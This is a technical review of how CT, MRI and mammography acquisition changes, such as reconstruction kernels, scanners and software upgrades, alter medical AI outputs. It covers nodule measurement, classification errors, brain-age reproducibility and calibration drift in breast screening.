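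One CT scan can yield many test images. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* used 100 chest scans, with noise added to the raw data to imitate two lower doses, and three kernels at each dose, including the original. Each nodule appeared in nine versions with visibly different textures. *How scan parameter choice affects deep learning-based coronary artery disease assessment* describes an earlier experiment that tested a commercial nodule detector on images reconstructed from 24 patients' raw data with 16 different settings. The kernel, the strength of noise reduction and the type of reconstruction all affected the detector's sensitivity.

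### Nodule size with soft and sharp kernels

A lung nodule is a small, rounded spot that is usually harmless but can be an early cancer. Its size largely determines the follow-up. The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, uses cut-offs of 6 and 8 mm in its guideline, so a small difference in measured diameter can change the advice a patient gets.

In *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, Soliman (2026) tested how much the reconstruction kernel alone changes that diameter. The model was a RetinaNet, a network that draws a box around each suspected nodule and gives it a confidence score. The images came from the American National Lung Screening Trial. Each scan had two reconstructions from the same raw data, one with a soft kernel (B30f) and one with a sharp kernel (B80f).

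The detector found 155 nodules in both versions. Their measured diameters differed by an average of 0.27 mm, ignoring the direction of the change. Eight of the 155 nodules (5.2%) moved into a different Fleischner size category.

A change of 0.27 mm looks trivial, but volume depends on the cube of the diameter. If a 6 mm nodule measures 6.27 mm, its calculated volume rises by 14%:

(6.27 / 6)³ = 1.14

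For a 10 mm nodule, the same change in diameter adds about 8%.

Soliman then extended the comparison to 367 nodules from 110 patients. This analysis counted a change of category only if the diameter had changed by more than 0.41 mm, the variation Soliman expected between repeat scans. Among nodules of 6 to 10 mm, 12% changed category (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%), compared with 5.9% of nodules of 3 to 6 mm. None above 10 mm did, because they are too far from the cut-offs to change category.

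The average change of 0.27 mm is smaller than that limit, so for a typical nodule, switching kernels matters less than the ordinary variation between scans. The risk is concentrated in the minority of nodules that change by more and lie near a cut-off. Some nodules moved up a category and others moved down, so a hospital could not fix the problem by subtracting a constant from every diameter. The exact share of people whose care would change is uncertain, because the Fleischner guideline is meant for nodules found by chance and screening programmes have their own categories.

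For nodules that the detector found with both kernels, its confidence did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.22). The comparison excluded any nodule that the detector found with one kernel but missed with the other.

### Simulated changes in noise and sharpness

To study other settings, Soliman used a computer to alter about 180 scans from another public collection, changing the noise, the kernel or the slice thickness one at a time. Adding noise lowered the detector's confidence, especially for nodules under 6 mm, but did not affect the measured diameter. Simulating a different kernel changed the measured diameter without lowering confidence.

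Noise affects small nodules more because they contain fewer voxels. A 10 mm nodule has about 16 times the volume of a 4 mm one. If the noise in each voxel is independent, the average reading across the smaller nodule is about four times as noisy.

If this separation holds in practice, a hospital that lowers its dose should check for missed small nodules, and one that changes its kernel should check for changes in measured nodule size. Soliman argues that a single image quality score would hide this difference.

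However, the simulations did not match real scanners. The simulated kernel changed diameters by about 1 mm, roughly four times as much as the real one, but it changed a measure of fine detail in the image texture only about an eighth as much. The real sharp kernel amplified fine-grained noise about fivefold, yet the detector's confidence held steady. The loss of confidence in the simulations may therefore depend on the kind of noise Soliman added, and real scanner changes may not divide so neatly into two effects.

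Noise also mostly lowered the detector's confidence without causing it to miss nodules. The experiments covered one detector and mainly solid nodules. Hazier "subsolid" nodules may be more vulnerable. *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment* (Siddiki, Gallego Manzano and colleagues, 2026) describes volume measurements of small subsolid nodules as particularly dependent on the reconstruction settings.

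Thick slices did cause misses in a pilot of the same detector reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026). The pilot used 21 scans containing 126 nodules that at least three radiologists had marked. The detector found 57 of them in the original images, 52 or 53 after noise was added, and 52 in simulated 3 mm slices. It found only 33 when software averaged the images into 5 mm slices, which blend small nodules into the surrounding air.

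### Changes that the file header did not record

A hospital cannot always detect such changes from the reconstruction kernel field in the DICOM header. Soliman checked this field in scans of a phantom, reconstructed with filtered back projection and with iterative reconstruction. The field contained "STANDARD" for both, although the images differed in noise and texture.

Soliman detected the difference from the pixels by calculating four numbers from small patches of each image: the amount of noise, the sharpness of edges, the ratio of fine to coarse detail, and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. Soliman calls this set of numbers a fingerprint of the acquisition. In the phantom, the fingerprint separated filtered back projection from iterative reconstruction with an AUC of 0.91 at the mildest iterative setting and 0.99 at the strongest. In patients' scans, it separated soft from sharp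 kernels with an AUC of about 0.95.

The paper shows a narrower problem with the header than its title suggests. The identical kernel labels came from the phantom, while the soft and sharp kernels in the patient study had different names, B30f and B80f. Soliman also compared the fingerprint with only one header field, and other fields might have recorded the use of iterative reconstruction. Still, the phantom result shows that images can change while the kernel's name stays the same, so a fingerprint could be useful for monitoring.

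### Solid nodules mistaken for calcified ones

A change of kernel can worsen results far more when the software also classifies nodules. Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, tested a commercial product, AVIEW LCS, on scans of 300 people in a Chinese screening programme. They looked for the nodule that would decide each person's follow-up, defined as the non-calcified nodule with the largest solid part. Two radiologists agreed that 111 people had such a nodule.

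| Result | Medium-soft kernel | Sharp kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Software found the radiologists' nodule | 97 of 111 | 91 of 111 |
| Software agreed on its type, where compared | 50 of 57 | 11 of 62 |
| Software correctly reported that a scan had such a nodule | 86 of 111 | 35 of 111 |
| Software correctly reported that a scan had none | 165 of 189 | 172 of 189 |

With the sharp kernel, the software found nearly as many of the nodules, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But of the 62 nodules compared, it labelled 46 as calcified that radiologists considered solid and free of calcium. Because calcified nodules did not count, sensitivity for the whole scan fell from 77.5% to 31.5%. In 58 of the 76 scans it wrongly cleared, the software had found the important nodule but labelled it as calcified.

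A likely reason is that a sharp kernel exaggerates edges and noise, pushing some voxels in a small nodule up to the high values typical of calcium. Mao and colleagues did not test this explanation. A very soft kernel caused a different error. Of 53 nodules that the radiologists judged solid, the model labelled 16 as nonsolid. Slice thickness made no significant difference, but the comparison covered only 1 to 2 mm, well below the 5 mm at which Soliman's detector failed.

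The radiologists had judged nodule type on the medium-soft images, which gave the software an advantage when it analyzed images made with the same kernel. This advantage is unlikely to explain a fall in agreement from 88% to 18%. The study had no tissue diagnoses, so it measured agreement with radiologists and not how many cancers the software would have missed.

In this programme, radiologists used the medium-soft images to find nodules and the sharp images to measure them. Hospitals that keep both sets need to send the right one to the AI. If they sent the wrong one, the results would look normal because the AI would still find and measure nodules, but it would report most of the scans that needed attention as clear.

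### Lung cancer risk scores that kept their ranking

Other experiments found little effect. Sybil, a freely available network, estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one CT scan. In *Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction*, Simon, Mikhael and colleagues ran it on pairs of images that differed in kernel or slice thickness but had the same main scan settings. For cancer within a year, the AUC was 0.98 with either a standard or a lung kernel in 1,961 pairs. In 1,288 pairs, it was 0.98 with 2 mm slices and 0.99 with 5 mm slices.

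These image samples are large, but few people develop lung cancer in a year, so some of the estimates are imprecise. The AUC was 0.84 with a standard kernel (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99) and 0.86 with a bone kernel. Such a test could miss a moderate loss of accuracy. When Simon and colleagues compared a combination of the best settings with a combination of the worst, the AUC did differ significantly for cancers in years two to four.

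The AUC also reflects only the ranking. In *Exploring the Impact of Acquisition and Reconstruction Parameters*, Zhuang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 169 scans with three kernels and two slice thicknesses and compared Sybil's scores directly. The same person's predicted risk varied between the six versions. Both findings can be true, but if a sharper kernel raised everyone's predicted risk, more people would exceed a fixed threshold for a further scan.

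*Evaluating the robustness of features generated by a foundation model from CT* (Aberle, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) examines a foundation model, a network trained on large numbers of unlabelled images so that others can reuse the features it extracts. The study used 59 scans, again in six versions. The features agreed closely with those from a reference version, with an average concordance of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical values. But predictions of which nodules were cancer varied between versions. Only seven of the 56 nodules with known outcomes were cancers, so much of that variation may be due to chance. The study supports the claim that the features are fairly stable, but it is too small to settle whether the predictions are.

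### Brain age on different MRI scanners

Brain-age models estimate a person's age from an MRI scan. An estimate well above the true age suggests that disease has damaged the brain, and researchers hope to use this gap to follow conditions such as multiple sclerosis. In *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis* (2025), Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues scanned 30 people with the disease and 10 healthy volunteers six times each within four hours, twice on each of three scanners (a 1.5-tesla Siemens, a 3-tesla Siemens and a 3-tesla GE).

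The participants' brains did not age measurably in an afternoon, so any difference came from the measurement. Bos and colleagues calculated the smallest change that each of three models could reliably detect in one person, using the formula for the repeatability and reproducibility coefficients.

| Model | Both scans on one scanner | Scans on different scanners |
|---|---|---|
| brainageR | 2.1 years | 6.6 years |
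| MIDI | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |
| DeepBrainNet | 2.4 years | 22.7 years |

Earlier studies found that multiple sclerosis adds 6 to 12 years to estimated brain age. Moving a patient to another scanner could therefore raise or lower the estimate by much of that amount, and by even more with DeepBrainNet. MIDI did best across scanners, but DeepBrainNet was more repeatable than MIDI on a single scanner, so a single-scanner test would not have revealed this weakness.

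DeepBrainNet consistently predicted lower ages from GE scans than from Siemens scans, but a fixed correction would not have solved the problem. On a measure of agreement that ignores constant differences, the two Siemens scanners scored 0.97 despite their different field strengths, while the GE scanner scored only about 0.6 against either of them. The GE scanner also used a different pulse sequence and receiving coil, so the manufacturer may not be the cause.

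Comparisons between groups were much more stable across scanners than measurements of individuals. On the GE scanner, DeepBrainNet estimated that people with multiple sclerosis had brains 5.2 years older, relative to their true age, than the healthy volunteers did. The difference was 4.5 years on each Siemens scanner. A model could therefore give sound group comparisons on one machine even if its estimates vary too much between machines to follow an individual patient.

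Giving a model the scanner type as an input does not necessarily remove the difference in its output between scanners. Satpathi, Gebre and colleagues (2025), in *Developing scanner change invariant brain age models for aging and dementia studies*, did this with two models and also adjusted the brightness of the images to match. In 113 people scanned on two manufacturers' machines within a week, the average difference in estimated brain age between machines was still 1.7 years for one model and 2.2 years for the other.

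### Prostate MRI at six hospitals

None of these studies ran a comparable same-day experiment on a model that detects cancer on MRI, but results from several hospitals show how much the acquisition might matter. Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues (*AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, 2025) tested a commercial product called Pi on 252 men at six British sites, with six scanners from two manufacturers. Pi gives each man a score from 1 to 5, and they used a threshold of 3.5 at every site.

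The AUC ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across sites, while specificity ranged from 23% to 83%. Two sites had almost the same AUC, 0.91 and 0.89, but specificities of 71% and 23%. At the site with 23% specificity, Pi would have flagged about three quarters of the men who did not have significant cancer.

Each site contributed a different group of only 42 men, so differences in their ages, prostates and reasons for referral could explain some of the gap. Giganti and colleagues suggest that two sites would benefit from their own thresholds because their equipment and protocols differ. The data are consistent with that explanation but can't distinguish it from differences between the patients.

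### Radiomics and a test on fruit

Radiomics means calculating many numerical features that describe the shape, brightness and texture of a region of an image, such as a tumour. A statistical model then uses these features to make a prediction. For example, the software that Mao and colleagues tested uses five brightness and texture features to sort nodules into solid, part-solid and nonsolid.

Khan, Bernatz and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios*, asked whether models work better across MRI protocols if they use only stable features. They scanned 16 pieces of produce (four kiwis, four limes, four apples and four onions) instead of patients, using five MRI pulse sequences. They then extracted 107 features from each scan and trained models to tell the four kinds of produce apart.

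According to the abstract, models that used eight features that stay stable across sequences kept an F1 score above 0.85, while models that used all the features lost 40% of their performance. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The detailed results are more mixed. When the training images came from one sequence, T2 mapping, and the test images from others, the eight stable features gave an F1 score of 0.86. All 107 features gave 0.29, a loss of about 70% and close to chance for four equally common kinds of fruit. But when the outlines of the fruit changed as well, models trained on another sequence, T2-HASTE, scored only 0.30 to 0.41 even with the stable features. The stable features averaged 0.68 when the outlines covered only the middle half of each fruit.

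The experiment also favoured the stable features, because an earlier study of the same kind of fruit phantom had selected them. The same 16 objects appeared in training and testing, and telling a kiwi from an onion is much easier than judging a tumour. But switching to another pulse sequence is a more drastic change than most scanner replacements, because it alters which tissue properties appear bright. The result is best taken as evidence about a mechanism. Khan and colleagues concluded that texture features can carry traces of the scanning technique that mislead a model elsewhere, whereas the eight stable features mostly described shape and overall brightness.

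### Why networks respond to texture and sharpness

Deep-learning models can also come to depend on texture and sharpness, even though they don't start from a list of features. The first layers of a typical image network apply small filters that multiply a few neighbouring pixels by learned weights and add the results. Many of these filters respond to edges, where neighbouring pixels differ.

Suppose the edge of a nodule goes from −850 HU in the lung to 50 HU in the nodule. A very sharp image may show this rise in a single step of 900 HU, while a soft kernel may spread it over three steps of 300 HU. A filter that subtracts each pixel from the next will give a peak response of 900 in the first image and 300 in the second, although the nodule is the same. Later layers combine these responses into a location, a size or a risk score, so the difference can carry through to the result.

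Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training images. If those images are all similarly sharp, training doesn't teach the network to give the same output at another sharpness. The network may even learn to use sharpness as a clue to disease. For instance, if a hospital that treats sicker patients also uses a sharp kernel, sharp images in the training data will show disease more often.

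Soliman found direct evidence that a network retains information about the kernel. For 737 nodules from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners, Soliman extracted the numbers that the detector computes before it gives an answer. Subtracting each nodule's soft-kernel numbers from its sharp-kernel numbers cancelled out the anatomy and left the effect of the kernel. This effect had nearly the same direction for all four manufacturers, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. A simple classifier trained to recognise sharp images from three manufacturers also recognised them from the fourth, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98.

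The detector contains information about kernels, although nobody trained it to recognise them. That information does not necessarily affect every output, and the detector's confidence stayed the same between real kernels. But the changes in diameter show that it affects some results. Because of the similarity between manufacturers, a hospital may be able to learn how a model responds to sharper images on one scanner and apply that knowledge to another.

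Varied training data can make a model's output less dependent on how a scan was acquired. *How scan parameter choice affects deep learning-based coronary artery disease assessment* cites a study in which a network for outlining lung nodules worked on both soft and sharp images only if it had been trained on both. Varied data may also explain Sybil's stable ranking. Its developers trained it on about 15,000 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, according to *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*, and that trial used many scanners and kernels. However, varied data does not guarantee stable output. DeepBrainNet was trained on 11,729 people from 18 datasets, far more than either of the other brain-age models, but it was the model whose estimates differed by up to two decades between scanners.

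## How can a model lose calibration without a visible error?

Suppose new processing software makes every mammogram slightly sharper, and an AI model's score for every woman rises by the same amount. The scores still rank the women in the same order, so the AUC does not change. But more women now reach the threshold, and any probability based on the scores is too high.

### The same shift in every score

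In a hypothetical example, a model reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. Healthy women's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of women with cancer follow the same curve centred on 2. The model alone decides whom to recall, and it recalls every woman who scores at least 1.645, as 5% of healthy women do.

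For two normal distributions, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, give a formula for the AUC:

AUC = Φ[(m₁ − m₀) / √(v₁ + v₀)]

Here m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the scores of women with cancer, m₀ and v₀ are the mean and variance for healthy women, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In the example, the AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.921. Adding 0.5 to every score raises both means equally, so the AUC stays at 0.921.

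| | Original scores | All 0.5 higher | All 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Specificity | 95% | 87% | 98% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 80% | 44% |
| Healthy women recalled | 496 | 1,251 | 158 |
| Cancers missed | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Recall rate | 5.5% | 13.2% | 1.9% |

The upward shift results in 13 more detected cancers but also 755 more recalls of healthy women, about 57 for each extra cancer. The downward shift results in 338 fewer recalls of healthy women but 16 more missed cancers.

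The AUC would also stay the same after a more complicated change, as long as the scores kept their order. *proxymate* (2026) gives a short proof, which shows that every diseased case that outscored a healthy one still does afterwards. The proof requires different scores to stay different. If a scale stopped at 100 and a shift pushed several women's scores up to that limit, those scores would tie and the AUC could change.

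The whole ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, stays the same too. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) therefore describes the curve and the AUC as measures of potential predictive ability. A screening programme operates at one point on the curve, and the shift moves it to another point.

Commercial software can show a similar pattern. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* found AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92 on two manufacturers' mammograms. At the same threshold, sensitivity was 90.1% and specificity was 86.4% on one manufacturer's images, compared with 81.8% and 89.7% on the other's. The images came from different examinations, so the equipment may not explain the whole difference.

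### How far the probabilities go wrong

Now suppose that the software also converts each score into a risk of cancer, and that these risks were correct before the shift. The calculation uses odds, the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. Before anyone looks at a mammogram, the odds are 80 to 9,920, or 1/124. A score s multiplies them by the height of the cancer curve at s divided by the height of the healthy curve:

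exp[−(s − 2)²/2] / exp[−s²/2] = e^(2s − 2)

The correct odds for a woman with score s are therefore:

odds(s) = e^(2s − 2) / 124

After the upward shift, her score reads s + 0.5, and the software calculates:

stated odds = e^(2(s + 0.5) − 2) / 124 = e × odds(s)

Every woman's stated odds are now too high by a factor of e, about 2.72. A stated risk of 10% means odds of 1/9. Dividing by 2.72 gives true odds of about 1/24.5, which is a risk of 3.9%. After the downward shift, the stated odds are too low by the same factor, so a stated risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 23%.

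The same shift can cause larger errors in a more accurate model's probabilities, because the size of the error depends on how well the model separates the two groups. If the cancer curve were centred on 3, the same shift of 0.5 would multiply the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

### Ranking, calibration and the operating point

A model can lose its ranking, lose its calibration or move to a different operating point, and these problems do not always occur together. The table shows four changes to the original example.

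| Change | AUC | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Stated risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold lowered to 1.145 | 0.921 | 13.2% | 80% | Correct |
| Every score raised by 0.5 | 0.921 | 13.2% | 80% | Too high |
| Scores stretched away from the threshold by half | 0.921 | 5.5% | 64% | Too extreme |
| Random error added to every score | 0.841 | 12.6% | 60% | Too extreme |

Lowering the threshold by 0.5 recalls the same women as raising every score by 0.5. Both changes move the operating point, but only raising the scores makes the stated risks wrong.

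Stretching the scores does the opposite. If every score's distance from the threshold grows by half, no score crosses it, so the programme recalls the same women. But a woman who scored 2.5, with a true risk of 14%, now has a stated risk of 28%. This would matter if doctors used the risk to decide how urgently to see her.

Random error (here with a standard deviation of 1) makes the ranking itself less accurate. The recall rate rises to 12.6%, nearly as high as after the upward shift, but sensitivity falls slightly. Raising the threshold to bring the recall rate back to 5.5% would lower sensitivity to about 42%, down from the original 64%. A clinic that saw only the higher recall rate could not tell this problem from a simple shift, and raising the threshold would make it miss more cancers.

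### Why staff may not notice

The software reports no fault because it receives a readable image and returns a score within the normal range. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, contrast the "hard failure" that a corrupted input can cause with the "soft failure" that follows a shift in the data. They associate soft failure with slow decline, which can go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. A scanner update can change the scores overnight, but each result still looks plausible.

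Radiologists may not see a problem in the images. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a study in which a hardly visible update made an AI recall about four times as many cases. In the Swiss programme that Blum and colleagues studied, neither the organisers nor the radiologists initially knew how much the scores differed between devices.

Diagnoses could expose the error, but they arrive late. A woman who is recalled has further tests soon afterwards, but if she is not recalled, any cancer may be found only through symptoms or at her next screening. The British evaluation of Google's mammography AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed women for 39 months in its retrospective phase. A clinic that waited that long to check a new scanner would use the wrong threshold for over three years.

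Upward shifts are easier to notice because they create more work. In a clinic that screens 200 women a week, the model in the example would normally flag about 11. After the upward shift it would flag 26, and staff would soon run short of appointments. After the downward shift it would flag four, which staff could mistake for normal weekly variation.

The downward shift can look like an improvement. The share of recalled women who have cancer rises from 9% to 18%, because only the highest scores still reach the threshold. Staff who judged the AI by its false alarms would think it had become more accurate. Women whose cancers were missed would get the same all-clear as healthy women. If radiologists also read every mammogram, they might find some of these cancers, which would make the AI's failure even harder to see.

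A simple count of flags would reveal either shift within a few weeks, if someone kept the count and took an unexplained fall as seriously as a rise.

### Calibration drift in other clinical models

Models that do not use images can also rank patients as well as before while their probabilities become less accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes models of acute kidney injury built on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003. Over the next nine years the AUC stayed around 0.75, but the predicted risks became increasingly too high. The share of patients with the condition fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same period.

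EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted further. Van Calster and colleagues report results from 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Surgeons operated on older patients over time, which raised the predicted risk, while better care reduced deaths.

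These models drifted mainly because patients and treatment changed, so their drift does not show how often scanners cause the problem. Changes in how predictors are measured are closer to the imaging case, and *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that Luijken's group found such changes caused miscalibration in nine real examples.

Luijken and colleagues also simulated 432 combinations of measurement conditions. Adding a constant to a measurement had no apparent effect on the AUC but made the model overstate risk. Calibration also worsened when measurements became more precise after the model was built. The AUC of a model with one predictor rose from 0.66 to between 0.68 and 0.78, but its calibration slope rose from 1 to between 2.2 and 3.2, so the stated risks were much too close to the average. The simulations used simple regression models, but they suggest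 that a better scanner could also make an AI's probabilities less reliable.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes two kinds of drift. In level drift, predicted risks are too high or too low overall, but the relative importance of the predictors stays the same. Adjusting the baseline risk corrects the error. In structural drift, the predictors' relationships with the outcome change, and the model needs re-estimating. The shifted mammography scores behave like level drift, because dividing all the odds by e would make every predicted risk correct again.

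In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. In a system that predicted deterioration in hospital patients, the AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months, while the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The AUC later fell to 0.78. A system for predicting sepsis showed the same pattern.

The system that used measurements from CT and MRI scans behaved differently. Its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 and then to 0.79, while its calibration slope fell only from 1.03 to 0.89. Kopanitsa did not isolate the effect of scanner changes, and we can't tell from one system what is typical of imaging. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that imaging models always keep their ability to rank cases.

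### When a constant shift is the wrong description

How an image is acquired can affect how a model ranks patients if the model has learned to use the scanner as a clue. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network trained to detect hip fractures on X-rays, with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex and other characteristics, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched the scanner and details such as the urgency of the request. Much of the network's apparent skill seems to have come from the circumstances of the scan, and a new scanner could remove or reverse those clues.

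A change may also affect only some patients. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a Siemens technique that images thinner breasts without the usual grid for blocking scattered X-rays and uses software to compensate. An update to that software could alter the model's scores only for women with thinner breasts.

If the downward shift in the example affected a random half of the women, sensitivity would be 44% in that half and 64% in the other. The AUC would not fall within either half, and for both halves combined it would fall only from 0.921 to 0.915, a difference that most studies are too small to detect.

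Some changes do little or no harm. A shift of 0.05 would raise the recall rate only from 5.5% to 6.0%. If a hospital uses the scores only to decide which scans radiologists read first, a shift that affects every scan equally does not change their order. But if the hospital has two scanners and only one changes, that scanner's patients will move up or down the queue for no medical reason.

### What shows that calibration has drifted

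A screening programme can see a change in its recall rate immediately, but the change does not prove calibration drift. Someone may have moved the threshold, or different people may be coming for screening. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds for three AI systems using only women aged 40 to 49. Applying these thresholds to women of all ages increased false positives by 130% to 232%. A stable recall rate does not prove that calibration is intact either, as the example with stretched scores shows.

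To show that calibration has drifted, a clinic needs the stated risks and the patients' actual outcomes from before and after the change. Without the earlier figures, it cannot tell whether the model has drifted or was always miscalibrated. The simplest test is to add up the risks, which gives the expected number of cancers, and compare the total with the number that occur. In the example, 80 women have cancer in every case. The risks add up to 80 originally, about 184 after the upward shift, and about 33 after the downward shift.

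This test can miss errors that cancel out, such as risks that are too high for some women and too low for others, but the calibration slope and curve can reveal them. The calibration intercept measures the overall error on a logarithmic scale and should be 0. After the upward shift, the intercept would be −1 and the slope would be 1. In a 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe a real heart-disease model that had a similar intercept, −1.04, when researchers tested it in Innsbruck. Its slope was only 0.63, so lowering all the odds equally would not have been enough to correct it.

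If the AI's score is not a probability, a clinic can still check whether women with the same score have the same cancer rate as before. In the example, 14% of women who score 2.5 have cancer before the upward shift, and fewer than 6% afterwards. Like a calibration curve, this comparison requires many cancer cases, so a screening clinic would have to use the new equipment for a long time before making it.

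The outcome data must include women who were not recalled, or the missed cancers will be left out of the calculation. The follow-up must also be equally long before and after the change. Schurz and colleagues found that, for the same readings, radiologists' sensitivity was 93% when counting cancers diagnosed within one year of the mammogram, but 54% when counting those diagnosed within three years.

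## What happened when breast-screening AI met different mammography equipment?

Breast screening offers the best real-world evidence on equipment changes, because programmes examine tens of thousands of similar women on a few types of machine and record who has cancer. Researchers in Scotland, England and Switzerland have run AI products on mammograms from such programmes and compared the results between machines or software versions.

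### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

NHS Grampian, which runs breast screening in and around Aberdeen, used five mammography machines, all Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Researchers from the university and the health service had Mia, an AI made by the British company Kheiron, score 55,916 examinations from April 2016 to March 2019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human readers had already decided every case, so the AI could not affect anyone's care.

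Mia ranked the examinations very well, with an AUC of 0.95 for the cancers the programme had found. But Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117 was far too low for these images. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the programme's 5.0%. It would have flagged 438 of the 450 cancers, but also more than 26,000 women in whom the programme had found no cancer.

The researchers then gave Kheiron a sample of local examinations, and the company calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. The researchers plotted the monthly recall rate at this threshold and saw it jump suddenly on four of the machines, at different times. Nobody had changed the AI, but the image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

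| Monthly recall rate | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, threshold 0.2938 | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The first reader's specificity was 95.1% before the upgrade and 95.6% after it, so the new images caused people no obvious difficulty.

Different women attended before and after the upgrade, but the machines were upgraded on different dates, and a change in the local population would not have coincided with each machine's upgrade. This is strong evidence that the upgrade was responsible. The study cannot show which part of the upgrade mattered, because version 1.8 included several changes that might alter the images.

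The upgrade does not explain the original 47.7% recall rate. About 82% of the examinations took place before it, so Mia must have recalled at least 36% of the women in that period, even if it recalled every woman afterwards. The preset threshold was wrong for the old software too, and the upgrade then made the new local threshold wrong.

Kheiron therefore set a separate threshold for each version, 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. Few women had been diagnosed with cancer since the upgrade, so the researchers supplied 35 extra cancer cases to make the second threshold less dependent on chance. They then tested both thresholds on 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used to set them.

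| | Preset threshold | Separate thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
| Cancers flagged, out of 303 | 298 (98.3%) | 277 (91.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |
| Share of flagged women with cancer | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

With the separate thresholds, the AI raised about 16,000 fewer flags and missed 21 more cancers, or roughly one cancer for every 760 flags removed. The 13.0% recall rate is for both software versions together, each with its own threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes it as the rate before the upgrade.

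Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers (cancers found between screening rounds). Flagging women at random at the same rate would have caught about 18.

A recall rate of 13.0% would still be too high for an AI working alone, since the UK standard is below 9%, and that applies after two readers and arbitration. Mia's recall rate also still varied across the five machines, from 11.9% to 15.5%, which is more than chance would readily explain, even though the machines were the same model and each software version had its own threshold.

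The study was retrospective and covered one product at one centre. In the University of Aberdeen's *Grampian team pioneers breast screening Artificial Intelligence*, the radiologist Gerald Lip says Mia was "too sensitive" when first applied to the local data and improved markedly after adjustment.

The same service later tested Mia prospectively. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* covers women whose mammograms the service read between February and October 2023. By then, the machines were running software version 1.10. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, 10,889 women took part. The increase in detection suggests that Mia was still useful despite the trouble with thresholds, but the service had to deal with at least one more version of the mammography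 software.

### Older and newer Hologic machines in England

Google's mammography AI also flagged a higher proportion of women examined on the Selenia Dimensions. In the retrospective phase of *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI performed about equally well on Hologic, Siemens and GE machines at five NHS services. The difference was larger between two Hologic models, where the AI recalled 6.3% of 77,840 women examined on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of 4,692 examined on the newer Dimensions.

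The two groups were different women, so the machines may not account for the whole gap. But a larger share of women attending for the first time cannot explain it. The AI recalled 7.1% of first-time attenders across all the services, so even a group made up entirely of them would probably have had a recall rate well below 10.9%.

Kheiron, too, had adjusted Mia using images from the Lorad Selenia and had not evaluated it on the newer Dimensions before the Aberdeen study. Two unrelated products therefore flagged more women than expected on the Dimensions. A test that recorded only the manufacturer's name would not have distinguished the two models.

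In the live phase, Google's researchers ran the AI at two London services between November 2023 and February 2024 without letting it affect care. They had set a threshold for each service using earlier records, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, they found the recall rates too high and raised both thresholds.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
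| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, raised threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 barely met this target. At service 2 the gap was still more than five points, so one adjustment based on two weeks of data was not enough there.

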